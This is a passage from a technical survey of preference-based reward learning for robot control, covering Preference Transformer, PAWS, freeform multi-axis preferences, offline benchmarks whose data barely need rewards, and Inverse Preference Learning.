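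Robometer learns to estimate progress from successful recordings, with targets that rise steadily from 0 to 1. Failed recordings have no obvious progress score, so a program pairs them with successful ones and labels the successful attempt as better. The program also labels videos that match the instruction as better than videos of other tasks, and forward motion as better than the same motion partly reversed. Every clip has eight frames, so Robometer cannot use length to tell which one is better.

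Liang and colleagues report that Robometer was a relative 32% better than earlier models at telling successful attempts from worse ones. Adding comparisons helped even when all the recordings showed successful attempts. But these comparisons all concern whether the robot did the task, so they don't show whether a particular person prefers a slow approach or a firm grip. *RoboReward* (2026) also trains a general reward model for many robots, but it scores each attempt only once, at the end.

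Human comparisons can adjust such models to what people want. *Preference VLM* (2025) starts from LIV, a vision-language model, and matched or exceeded PEBBLE on five Meta-World tasks with half as many labels. *CLIFT* (2026), which adapts a large pre-trained robot model to humanoid tasks, uses 100 human comparisons of whole attempts. The evaluator picks the attempt that does the task better, with cleaner grasps, smoother motion and safer contact.

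In *CLIFT*, a vision-language model proposes several sets of rewards for the attempts, and human comparisons determine which sets to keep. *CLIFT* then trains a single reward model for all the tasks on the kept sets, because a clean grasp or a gentle contact looks much the same across tasks.

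## What a comparison asks and how credit is assigned over time

An evaluator in *CLIFT* gives one answer about a whole attempt, even if it contains a clean grasp, a jerky lift and a gentle landing. A reward model has to turn such answers into a score for every time step. Working out which steps led to the answer is called *credit assignment*.

The Bradley–Terry model adds up the rewards in a segment, so one label raises the reward of every step in the winning segment and lowers the reward of every step in the losing segment, all by the same amount. Suppose two clips show an arm carrying a cup for 49 steps, and in one of them it drops the cup at step 50. If the first 49 steps look alike in both clips, the increases and decreases cancel, and the label mainly lowers the reward for the drop. If the arm also moved faster in the clip with the drop, the label lowers the reward for speed as well.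 Only other comparisons, in which a fast arm keeps hold of the cup, can correct that.

### Rewards that depend on earlier steps

Some preferences do not fit this model. For example, a labeler might want a simulated hopper to do two backflips in each jump. When it lands upright after two flips, its joint angles, height and speed can be the same as after one flip. A reward that depends only on the current state and action would then score both landings equally.

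Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, trained a hopper on this task with 300 human answers. It learned the double backflip, while a hopper trained with an ordinary reward network did not. Their reward model is a transformer that predicts preferences from a weighted sum:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t w^1_t \hat r^1_t}{\exp \sum_t w^1_t \hat r^1_t + \exp \sum_t w^2_t \hat r^2_t}$$

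$\hat r_t$ depends on every step of the segment up to $t$. The *importance weight* $w_t$ depends on the whole segment, including the steps after $t$, and the weights in a segment add up to 1.

The weights come from *attention*, the operation a transformer uses to relate the items in a sequence to one another. The network first turns each step, together with the steps before it, into a vector. From that vector it computes the reward $\hat r_t$ and two further vectors, a query $q_t$ and a key $k_t$. Multiplying one step's query by every step's key and rescaling the results gives positive shares that add up to 1. Averaging these shares over all $H$ queries gives the weight:

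$$w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_t)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{t'})}$$

Suppose a three-step segment ends in a fall and has rewards of 0.2, 0.2 and −1.0. With equal weights, its score is −0.2. With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, its score is −0.76, so one bad step can decide the comparison.

Kim and colleagues labeled random pairs from fixed datasets themselves, using 100 to 1,000 labels per dataset. They then trained policies on each learned reward with the same offline algorithm. One alternative was an ordinary network that sees only the current step. Another was an LSTM, an older type of network for sequences, whose reward depends on history but which counts every step equally. The table averages four datasets per row and eight runs per dataset, with normalized scores for the first two rows and success rates for the arm:

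| Tasks | Ground-truth reward | Current step only | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopper and walker | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The gain is large in the mazes, where the direction the ant is heading matters. In the second row, nearly all of the lead over the ordinary network comes from the two hopper datasets, and the methods are about level on the walker. On the arm, the lead is two points, with standard deviations of four to nine points on most datasets. The LSTM also has access to history and did much worse in the mazes, but it differs from Preference Transformer in both its architecture and its use of equal weights, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

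Kim and colleagues plotted the weights over time for one successful and one failed attempt at a large maze. The weights spiked when the ant turned right toward the goal and when it flipped onto its back, whereas the reward rose as the ant approached the goal and fell when it flipped. The two examples were hand-picked, but they fit the idea that a few moments decide a person's answer. Simpler reward models did worse with human labels than with scripted ones on some tasks, and the two kinds of label often disagreed.

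During policy training, the reward at each step is $\hat r_t$ alone, without the importance weights, and Kim and colleagues leave using the weights there to future work. This is a problem because a step's weight also scales how strongly a label corrects its reward. A step with a weight of 0.01 gets a hundredth of the correction it would get with a weight of 1, yet its poorly constrained reward counts as much as any other when the policy learns.

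### Weighting whole segments

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, argue that this mismatch affects most preference-based methods. Training fits the total score of a segment, but the policy then learns from the scores of single steps. A three-step segment with a total of 3 could have step scores of 1, 1 and 1, or of 3, 0 and 0. Both fit the labels equally well but would train the policy differently.

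Their method, PAWS, uses the learned scores only as totals. It works on a fixed dataset and learns an *advantage* $A(s,a)$, which measures how much better an action is than what the policy would usually do in that state. The Bradley–Terry formula applies as before, with advantages in place of rewards. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those from good segments:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{\tau} \sum_{(s,a)\in\tau} \exp\!\left(\frac{A(\tau)}{\lambda}\right) \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

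$A(\tau)$ is the total advantage of segment $\tau$, and every action in the segment gets the same weight. With $\lambda = 1$, a segment with a total advantage of 3 has a weight of $e^3 \approx 20.1$, no matter how the network divides the 3 among its steps. If each step were weighted by its own advantage instead, each step of the first version above would get a weight of 2.7, and the steps of the second would get 20.1, 1 and 1.

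The constant $\lambda$ controls how selective the imitation is. Taranovic and colleagues set it using the *effective sample size*, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of segment $i$. Four segments with totals of 3, 1, 1 and 0 have an effective sample size of 1.7 when $\lambda = 1$, because the best one has most of the weight, and 3.4 when $\lambda = 3$. PAWS searches for the $\lambda$ that makes the effective sample size a chosen share of the dataset, which was 10% on Meta-World. In tests on three tasks, 10% worked best with 500 labels, and a larger share worked best with 50.

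These are average success rates on ten Meta-World tasks, with ten runs per task. The third row keeps PAWS's advantage network but weights each step by its own advantage:

| Method | 50 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating all the data equally | 46% | 57% |
| Preference Transformer | 50% | 74% |
| Step weights | 40% | 67% |
| PAWS | 51% | 78% |

With 50 labels, weighting single steps was worse than ignoring the labels, and PAWS led Preference Transformer by only about one point. With 500 labels, PAWS led Preference Transformer by five points and step weights by 11. A further test suggests that segment length caused the difference. Taranovic and colleagues trained a transformer as the advantage network on 64-step segments, then computed the weights over shorter ones. Success fell from 78% with 64 steps to 76% with 32, 70% with 16 and 64% with 8.

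The labels in these tests came from a program that preferred segments whose actions an expert policy would probably have taken. Taranovic and colleagues also recruited ten people outside the research team, each of whom labeled 50 pairs on two tasks. PAWS reached 86% success at opening a door, compared with 77% for Preference Transformer and 74% for plain imitation. At pressing a button, the rates were 56%, 55% and 45%, respectively. Under the stricter of two statistical corrections, PAWS's lead on the door task was significant against all six alternatives except Preference Transformer.

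PAWS does not assign credit within a segment. If an arm carries a cup well for 40 steps and then drops it, the carrying gets the same low weight as the drop. This weakness did not show in the datasets because each segment came from one of four policies of different skill, so its quality was fairly even. Taranovic and colleagues expect step weights to do better when good and bad actions alternate at random. They consider skill that varies between segments more realistic for recordings by several human operators. That is plausible for short segments, but less so for a whole household task.

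### Asking about one quality at a time

Better credit assignment doesn't fix the problem of an ambiguous question. Suppose a robot has to move toast from a tray to a plate. In one attempt it uses a spatula but drops the toast. In the other it succeeds, but grabs the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. If labelers split evenly between the two attempts, the reward model learns to predict a 50% chance that either is preferred, and it learns nothing from these labels about hygiene or dropping toast.

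Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let the labeler judge each quality separately. The labeler watches two full attempts side by side and picks a winner on each of several *axes*, such as speed, hygiene or quality of plating, which can be in the labeler's own words. A single reward model takes the video and the name of an axis, so "fast" and "speed" can share what it learns. Its loss for a pair of attempts adds up one Bradley–Terry term per axis:

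$$\mathcal L = -\sum_{k} \log \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(\tau^+_k \mid l_k)\, -\, r(\tau^-_k \mid l_k)\right)}}$$

Here $l_k$ is the name of axis $k$, and $\tau^+_k$ and $\tau^-_k$ are the winner and loser on that axis. The same attempt can win on hygiene and lose on plating. As in Preference Transformer, the score at each moment depends on everything up to that moment.

The scores then become part of the instruction given to the policy, a *vision-language-action model*. This is a large pretrained network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. In training, the policy imitates every recorded attempt, good or bad, alongside text stating how that attempt scored on each axis. At test time, the user writes the desired scores into the instruction. For example, to send a cube to the orange bowl, the user requests 2.0 on the orange-bowl axis and slightly negative scores on the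 blue and yellow ones. Torne and colleagues repeat the cycle, collecting new attempts from the improved policy and new labels for them.

They tested four tasks on a real Franka arm, with 20 attempts per method. *Filtered imitation* copies the original demonstrations plus the robot's successful attempts, so it uses only success or failure. The two "overall" rows train the same kind of score-conditioned policy from the question of which attempt is better overall:

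| Method | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Filtered imitation | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall, more labels | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Freeform preferences | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

The headline gain of 38 percentage points is the difference between 75% and the 37% of filtered imitation, averaged over these four tasks. The cube task inflates the gain somewhat because it tested whether a user can choose the bowl, and the other methods had no axis for that, so they put the cube in roughly random bowls. Without the cube task, the averages are 73% and 40%. The standard error on a single result is often about ten points.

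The freeform method used 295 labeled pairs for the toast, 325 for the table, 239 for the shorts and 250 for the cube. The toast pairs produced 1,477 answers, or about five each. To test whether the extra answers alone explained the gain, Torne and colleagues collected 800 to 1,625 overall labels per task for the "more labels" row. This matched the number of freeform answers on every task except the shorts, where it would have taken too long. Labeling several axes per pair was about 1.85 times faster per label because the labeler watches the videos only once, but a pair with five answers still takes about 2.7 times as long as a pair with one.

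Only the toast labelers named their own axes. They used 41 phrasings, which the researchers condensed to five axes for the policy. On the other three real tasks, the researchers fixed the axes in advance. The real-robot evidence is therefore stronger for asking separate questions than for letting people invent the questions.

Two simulated tasks help to separate the effects of the method's parts. The first was to put bread and then a can into the right boxes without dropping them. Policies trained on freeform preferences succeeded 84% of the time with 70 pairs and 350 answers, and those trained on overall preferences succeeded 79% of the time with 350 answers, a difference within the margin of error. Methods that learned from success or failure stayed below 20%. A version that combined the freeform scores into one weight per attempt, much as PAWS does for segments, reached 18%. On this task,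 conditioning the policy on scores seems to have mattered more than having several axes.

The second task was to quickly place a nut on the right-hand peg of two. The recorded data included fast attempts on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. With 100 pairs and two axes, speed and peg, the freeform policy succeeded every time in about 253 steps, while policies trained on overall preferences took more than 390. The freeform policy had combined the speed of the fast left-peg attempts with the target of the slow right-peg ones. When Torne and colleagues asked the same policy for the left peg, it succeeded every time in 242 steps. The overall-preference policies could also be steered to the left peg, succeeding in 96% to 97% of attempts, but they took over 375 steps.

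Asking separate questions may also help assign credit over time. In one recording of the table-setting task, the freeform reward for each item rose around the moment the arm placed it, while the reward learned from overall labels jumped near the end, when nothing important was happening. A label about the cup depends mostly on what happens to the cup, so fewer steps could explain it.

### Feedback in words and live ratings

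A labeler can say what is wrong with a clip without comparing it to a second one. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows the labeler one attempt and asks how it should change. An answer might be "move more slowly". Before collecting these answers, the method trains two networks that turn attempts and sentences into vectors. If a sentence describes how attempt B differs from attempt A, training aligns its vector $\psi$ with the difference $\phi_B - \phi_A$. These training sentences describe a difference without saying which attempt is better.

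When a person comments on an attempt with vector $\phi$, adding the comment's vector $\psi$ gives a vector $\phi + \psi$ that represents an imaginary improved attempt. The reward model learns to score this improved attempt above the original. It also learns to score it above the imaginary attempts that other comments would have produced, since the person chose to mention this change first.

Suppose the vectors have two entries, for speed and for distance from a pan, and the reward is $w_1 \times \text{speed} + w_2 \times \text{distance}$. "Move faster" has the vector $(1, 0)$ and "stay farther from the pan" has $(0, 1)$. If a person says "move faster", the first comparison favors weights with $w_1 > 0$ and the second favors weights with $w_1 > w_2$. An ordinary comparison of two clips that differ in both speed and distance would not establish either inequality.

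Ten people each gave 20 comments and, separately, 20 ordinary comparisons on a real arm that had to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan. Comments scored 23.9% higher on average in the survey and took 11.3% less time per question, even though people had to type them. People also gave significantly higher ratings to the attempts picked as best by the reward learned from comments than to those picked by the reward learned from comparisons. Eight of the ten called comparisons convenient, while six said the same of comments.

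The robot chose among 32 recorded attempts, so the study shows that comments can identify a preferred attempt but does not test whether they can train a new policy. The method also needs training data for its vectors. Hirota and colleagues generated this data from hand-designed features such as speed and distance to the pan. They note that comments about objects missing from the data remain a problem.

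People can also rate a robot continuously while it practices, but their standards change. Someone may reward a robot for exploring a room early on and later penalize the same wandering because they expect it to head for the goal. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) converts such ratings into comparisons between moments close together in time. Each five-second window contains ten consecutive ratings, and comparing every pair gives 45 comparisons. Ratings that differ by less than 5% of the scale count as equal.

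The ratings came from an earlier study in which 50 people each guided simulated agents for five to ten minutes per task. Ji and Chen train one reward model per person, combine the models' predictions into shared preference labels, and train a final model on those labels. The final model replaces the human ratings once people stop giving them.

In all three test environments (a bowling game, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek), Ji and Chen report better results than with a model trained to predict the ratings directly. The version that combines all 50 people's models also beat rewards written by experts. Without that pooling, the advantage depended on how good a person's ratings were. None of the environments involves a robot arm, and with five-second windows the method never directly compares an early, clumsy attempt with a later, skilled one.

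## Learning from a fixed dataset, and benchmarks that barely need labels

Preference Transformer and PAWS both learned from existing recordings, without the robot practicing. This suits physical robots, because a half-trained policy can't damage anything while it learns, and the clips for the labeler already exist. Such methods are hard to test, however, because good recordings can produce a good policy by themselves. On many standard datasets, the policy does well even if every reward is zero.

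### Labeling recordings instead of practice

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, set out the basic offline procedure, which they call OPRL. It starts from a dataset of trajectories with no rewards. The recordings may show other tasks, or a robot moving at random. The procedure has six steps:

1. Cut the recordings into segments and form a large set of candidate pairs.
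2. Ask the labeler to compare a few random pairs, and fit an ensemble of seven reward networks to the answers with the Bradley–Terry model.
3. Score the candidate pairs by how informative an answer would be, and show the labeler the best ones.
4. Refit the networks, and return to step 3 until the feedback budget runs out.
5. Use the networks to compute a reward for every step in the dataset.
6. Run an ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the result.

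PEBBLE has to relabel its buffer repeatedly, but OPRL computes the rewards only once, after the last label. In step 3, Shin and colleagues score each pair by how much the networks disagree. If a fraction $p$ of the networks favors the first segment, the score is $p(1-p)$, so a 4–3 split among seven networks scores 0.245 and a unanimous vote scores 0. They also tried information gain and replacing the ensemble with *dropout*, which switches off random parts of one network to get varied predictions from it.

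For step 6 they mostly used *advantage-weighted regression* (AWR), which imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that turned out well:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\log \pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R_{s,a}-V(s)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $R_{s,a}$ is the return that followed action $a$ in state $s$, $V(s)$ is the usual return from that state, and $\beta$ controls how selective the imitation is.

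### Fifteen comparisons in a maze

In D4RL's Maze2D tasks, the policy pushes a ball through a maze to a fixed target. The recorded data shows the ball moving between random places. Shin and colleagues gave OPRL five random comparisons and then ten that it chose one at a time, all answered by a scripted teacher. In the small Umaze layout, the policy trained with these 15 comparisons performed close to AWR trained with the true reward on all one million recorded steps. In the larger Medium maze, 15 comparisons were not enough to match the true reward.

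The next table compares the selection rules on five datasets, with three runs each. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 matches AWR with the true reward. The Umaze scores are measured after 10 comparisons and the Medium scores after 15.

| Dataset | Random pairs | Ensemble disagreement | Ensemble information gain | Dropout disagreement | Dropout information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
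| Maze2D Umaze | 78 | 94 | 89 | 88 | 61 |
| Maze2D Medium | 72 | 86 | 71 | 53 | 44 |
| Half-cheetah, random recordings | 96 | 114 | 101 | 84 | 92 |
| Merging traffic | 110 | 89 | 92 | 86 | 84 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 80 | 105 | 159 | 49 | 65 |

Shin and colleagues recommend ensemble disagreement, which scored highest on three of the five tasks. They write that it beat random pairs on all five, but random pairs did better on the traffic task. The ranking looks fragile. Disagreement's lead over random pairs in the Medium maze fell from 15 points to less than one under the interquartile mean, an average that gives less weight to extreme runs. When Shin and colleagues replaced AWR with *conservative Q-learning* (CQL), another offline algorithm, random pairs beat disagreement in both mazes.

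Shin and colleagues also ran a small study with people. Six participants each labeled 100 random pairs from the Medium maze, and OPRL used 15 of the 600 answers. The policy's return was 122.6 when the 15 were chosen by disagreement and 122.5 when they were chosen at random, compared with 134.6 for the true reward, so people's answers were good enough to teach the task. When each participant's own 100 answers formed the pool, the average return was 119.8 with random choice and 117.3 with disagreement. Shin and colleagues think that active selection matters more when there are more pairs to choose from.

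OPRL can also produce behavior that nobody recorded. All six participants taught the ball to circle an open maze counterclockwise, although the recordings contained no complete circuit, so the policy had to join pieces of different trajectories. In a version of the cart-and-pole task, the dataset was 1,000 random trajectories of 200 steps. The learned policy kept the pole balanced and in view for 111 steps per trajectory, compared with 23 in the recordings. Another policy learned to spin the pole counterclockwise and did so for 190 steps, compared with 72 in the recordings.

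### When a constant reward does as well

Shin and colleagues also checked whether D4RL's datasets need a reward at all. They trained AWR with the true reward, with every reward set to the dataset's average, and with every reward set to zero. These are the returns for some of the datasets:

| Dataset | True reward | Average everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
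| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 | 0% |
| Hopper, expert | 572 | 617 | 428 | 18 | 0% |
| Half-cheetah, medium-replay | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 | −286 | 4.6% |
| Half-cheetah, random | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 | 20.0% |
| Maze2D Medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |

"Medium" recordings come from a half-trained policy, and "medium-replay" ones from its whole training history up to that point. The last column measures how much the policy loses without a real reward:

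$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max\big(\text{true} - \max(\text{average}, \text{zero}, \text{random}),\, 0\big)}{\text{true} - \min(\text{average}, \text{zero}, \text{random})} \times 100\%$$

For the Medium maze, the true reward scores 134.6. The best alternative is the random policy, at 44.8, and the worst is the average reward, at 30.5, so the degradation is $(134.6-44.8)/(134.6-30.5) = 89.8/104.1 = 86.3\%$. For the medium hopper dataset, the average reward beats the true reward, so the numerator is zero.

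Twelve of the 17 datasets had degradation below 17%. Shin and colleagues tested OPRL mainly on the other five, the ones in the earlier table of selection rules.

On the medium hopper dataset, OPRL's policies scored between 89 and 94 on the 0-to-100 scale, depending on the selection rule, but a policy trained with a constant reward scored 104. Even on the random half-cheetah recordings, which Shin and colleagues kept, a policy trained with a reward of zero scored 80. In the Umaze layout, a policy trained with a constant reward scored only 13, so OPRL's score of 94 there does come from the labels.

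The result also depends on the offline algorithm, because the reward can matter little under AWR but a lot under CQL on the same dataset. On the medium-replay half-cheetah dataset, CQL achieved a return of 5,603 with the true reward, 1,145 with the average reward and −512 with zero reward.

### Why a wrong reward can work

When every reward is zero, the return $R_{s,a}$ and the usual return $V(s)$ are both zero, so AWR gives every recorded action a weight of $e^0 = 1$. It then copies all the recorded actions equally, which is known as *behavior cloning*. If an expert made the recordings, the learned policy performs at an expert level too.

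Even a constant positive reward can be informative if some recordings end early. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount of 0.99, a hopper that falls after 200 steps has a return of 87 from its first step, and one that stays up for 1,000 steps has a return of 100. AWR therefore gives more weight to the longer attempt, although the reward includes no penalty for falling.

Copying does not explain everything, though. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on hopper recordings with rewards that were zero, random or the true reward multiplied by −1. Many of these policies did much better than behavior cloning and better than the policy that made the recordings. Some beat policies trained on the true reward.

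Li and colleagues attribute this to *pessimism*. An offline algorithm can't try actions that aren't in the dataset, and its critic may greatly overestimate their value. Most offline algorithms therefore lower the estimated value of anything that leads away from the recorded data. The resulting policies tend to keep the robot in familiar states for a long time, a tendency Li and colleagues call the survival instinct.

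Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount is 0.99, and the negated reward is −0.5 at every step. A hopper that stays in familiar states forever has a return of $-0.5/0.01 = -50$. Another hopper falls after ten steps and reaches a state with no recorded continuation in the dataset. A fully pessimistic algorithm assigns that state the worst possible value, −100, so the estimated return for falling is about $-4.8 - 0.904 \times 100 = -95$. Staying upright therefore has the higher estimated return, even though the negated reward penalizes it.

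This calculation depends on how the algorithm treats the end of an episode. Li and colleagues deleted the terminal steps from the hopper and walker datasets before training on wrong rewards. With those steps included, a standard algorithm would have counted zero reward after the fall, so falling (−4.8) would have scored higher than standing (−50).

### What the theorem requires

Li and colleagues prove that a pessimistic algorithm can learn a nearly optimal policy from a wrong reward under three main conditions. The data must cover the states and actions that the best policy would visit, and the algorithm must be pessimistic enough. The data must also have a *positive bias*, meaning that any policy that stays within the data and is nearly optimal for the wrong reward is also nearly optimal for the true one. Under these conditions, the learned policy is also unlikely to leave the recorded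 states, and the guarantee tightens with more data and more pessimism.

The result depends mostly on the positive bias, and assuming that bias comes close to assuming the conclusion. The proof also shows that pessimism alone is enough to keep a policy within the data over the long run. Behavior cloning does not guarantee this, because a recorded action can lead to a state where the recordings stop.

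Data can acquire a positive bias in ordinary ways. An expert's recordings have it because a policy can stay within them only by acting like the expert. Recordings also have it when bad attempts are cut short, so that longer attempts tend to be better. Li and colleagues call this a *length bias*, and it can arise even when a poor policy made the recordings.

The bias can also conflict with what a person wants, and Li and colleagues warn that offline learning may then fail even with the right reward. This is a concern for preference-based learning because someone may want a style of movement that is rare in the recordings.

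### Sixteen thousand policies trained on good and bad rewards

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies with five offline algorithms. Two of these, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic. The others were CQL, *implicit Q-learning* (IQL), which most offline preference papers use, and Decision Transformer, which predicts actions given a target return.

On D4RL, the results follow the type of recording:

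- On datasets with a strong length bias, such as the medium hopper and walker recordings, ATAC and PSPI generally did well with any of the wrong rewards. IQL sometimes did, and CQL failed on almost all the walker datasets.
- On the walker and half-cheetah expert recordings, all five algorithms reached expert level with wrong rewards.
- On the medium-replay hopper and walker recordings, which mix the behavior of many policies, wrong rewards generally did worse than the true one. There are many ways to stay within such data, and most of them are not good.
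- Every half-cheetah recording lasts 1,000 steps, so there is no length bias. Wrong rewards mostly did no better than behavior cloning.

The same effect appeared on 15 Meta-World tasks, with ten recordings per task from a scripted expert and 100 from the same expert with noise added. ATAC and PSPI trained on wrong rewards usually matched or beat behavior cloning. Successful recordings ended with a signal that the task was done, while failures timed out after 500 steps, which creates another length bias.

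Li and colleagues estimate the bias by dividing the best achievable return by the difference between that return and the return of the worst of the three wrong-reward policies. If the best return is 100 and the worst wrong-reward policy scores 80, the estimate is $100/20 = 5$. If that policy scores 20, the estimate is $100/80 = 1.25$. With ATAC, the estimate was infinite for the hopper and walker expert datasets because no wrong reward lowered the policy's return.

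### Datasets on which the reward matters

Because of these findings, Choi and colleagues built new datasets for LiRE, their method of ranking segments in a list. For the main Meta-World set, they trained three SAC policies per task on the true reward and kept all the robot's experience up to the point where it succeeded about half the time. Training speeds differed, so the success rate at the cutoff ranged from 32% to 78%. A second set mixes expert recordings with noisy recordings, random ones and recordings of the wrong task. They also made replay datasets for three DMControl tasks.

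They then ran IQL on each dataset with the true reward and with the three wrong rewards used by Li and colleagues. Averaged over the eight main Meta-World tasks, the success rate was 86% with the true reward, 10% with zero rewards, 9% with random rewards and 0.3% with negated rewards. On the DMControl walker task, the return was 840 with the true reward and at most 234 with any of the wrong ones.

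The zero-reward results also give a floor for methods that use labels. The ordinary reward model and LiRE each had 500 labels from a scripted teacher:

| Task | True reward | Zero reward | Ordinary reward model | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press Topdown | 88% | 12% | 10% | 67% |
| Button Press Topdown Wall | 56% | 2% | 0% | 79% |
| Sweep Into | 79% | 25% | 25% | 49% |
| Box Close | 93% | 1% | 10% | 52% |
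| Dial Turn | 75% | 16% | 50% | 79% |
| Lever Pull | 98% | 1% | 51% | 96% |
| Sweep | 98% | 0% | 80% | 78% |
| Drawer Open | 100% | 26% | 98% | 99% |

With 500 labels, the ordinary reward model did no better than a reward of zero on the first three tasks. This was partly because of the short training already noted, since with longer training the model reached 33%, 25% and 36%. Without the zero-reward column, 25% on Sweep Into would look like a small gain rather than none.

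In the same comparison, LiRE's 500 labels closed 97% of the performance gap between training with the zero reward and training with the true one on the DMControl walker, but only 23% on the humanoid walking task.

Both Li and colleagues and Choi and colleagues used Meta-World, but they got opposite results. A benchmark's name is therefore a poor guide to whether its data need a reward, which depends on who made the recordings and how the recordings ended. Choi and colleagues also checked only IQL. ATAC and PSPI were more robust to wrong rewards in Li and colleagues' tests, so anyone using a more pessimistic algorithm on these datasets would need to repeat the check.

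### Recent papers and the controls they use

D4RL remains a common benchmark. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) tests its method, SARA, only on D4RL and names this as a limitation. SARA scores behavior by its similarity to the preferred clips as a group, which is meant to make it less sensitive to labeling mistakes. To test this, the researchers flipped up to 40% of the existing preference labels, most of which came from people. The main comparison includes a baseline trained on the true reward but none trained on zero or random rewards.

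Some of Rajaram and colleagues' results look like the survival instinct, where good recordings make up for a poor reward. On the medium-expert walker dataset, Preference Transformer scored 109 with 20% of the labels flipped, against 108 for the true reward, even though the correlation between its rewards and the true rewards was only 0.11. On the medium-expert hopper dataset, with no labels flipped, the correlation was −0.09 and the policy scored 90, against 81 for the true reward. The researchers suggest instead that rewards learned from good labels can outperform the true reward on expert-heavy data. Correlation can't settle which explanation is right, because a reward that gives credit at different moments may still favor the same policies. Training with zero rewards could show whether the recordings alone were enough.

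The evidence for SARA is stronger on the medium-replay datasets, where Li and colleagues found that training with wrong rewards usually fails. With 20% of the labels flipped, SARA scored 83 on the hopper task, compared with 50 for Preference Transformer.

*Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports results on D4RL's locomotion tasks and on Adroit, its set of robot-hand tasks. The average locomotion score was 78.5 with the learned reward, compared with 78.3 with the true reward and 55.3 with an ordinary reward network. The largest gain was on the medium-replay hopper, from 2 to 95. *LEASE* (2024) used the same two groups of tasks. Adroit may not separate methods well, since Rajaram and colleagues found that its scores varied a lot between runs and were similar for every method.

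Other recent work has moved to datasets where learning depends on the reward. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Choi and colleagues' Meta-World datasets because random and constant rewards fail on them. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) mainly uses DMControl data collected by a policy that explored without a task, and cites the survival instinct as its reason for avoiding D4RL.

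The most useful control, recommended by Li and colleagues, is to train the same algorithm on the same data with wrong rewards. The best score from those runs is the baseline, and only a method's gain above it can be attributed to the labels. Because AWR and CQL gave such different results on the same recordings, the baseline has to be measured separately for each algorithm. Behavior cloning is an easier check. In Taranovic and colleagues' tests with 50 labels, it did nearly as well as PAWS, so most of PAWS's success came from the recordings.

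Papers also need to state how they treat episodes that end early. Those that claim to choose better questions should compare their method with choosing pairs at random. With Shin and colleagues' six participants, random pairs did as well as pairs chosen by disagreement.

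## Learning a policy without a reward model

Most of the methods so far train a reward model and then run a separate reinforcement learning algorithm on it. That algorithm tends to find and favor behavior to which the model assigns too much reward.

Some methods skip the reward model and train the critic or the policy directly on comparisons. This removes a network, along with decisions about its size and when to stop training it, but engineers also lose the uses of a learned reward. They can plot a learned reward over a recording to see which moments receive high reward, as Kim and colleagues did for the ant in the maze. They can also use it to score new experience or to train a different policy later, whereas a policy network only outputs actions.

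### The reward inside a Q-function

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, remove the reward model but keep the critic. Their method, IPL, starts from the Bellman equation, which the critic of any fixed policy satisfies:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb E_{s'}[V(s')]$$

Here $V(s')$ is the value of the next state under that policy. Reinforcement learning usually knows $r$ and solves for $Q$. IPL rearranges the equation to solve for $r$:

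$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb E_{s'}[V(s')]$$

For a fixed policy, each reward function has exactly one Q-function and each Q-function has exactly one reward function. A separate reward network would therefore hold no extra information. Substituting $r_Q$ into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t r_Q(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t r_Q(s^1_t,a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t r_Q(s^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

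and the usual cross-entropy loss now trains $Q$. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the critic gives 5.0 to an action and 5.0 to the state that follows. The implied reward is $5.0 - 4.5 = 0.5$. If a labeler prefers the segment containing this step, training might raise $Q$ to 5.2, which raises the implied reward to 0.7.

IPL is meant to find the best policy rather than evaluate a fixed one, so it alternates between two updates. The first fits $Q$ to the labels. The second needs no labels, so it can use every recording. It updates $V$ with an ordinary offline algorithm, usually IQL, which estimates how well the better recorded actions turn out. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, with more weight on those whose $Q$ value exceeds $V$.

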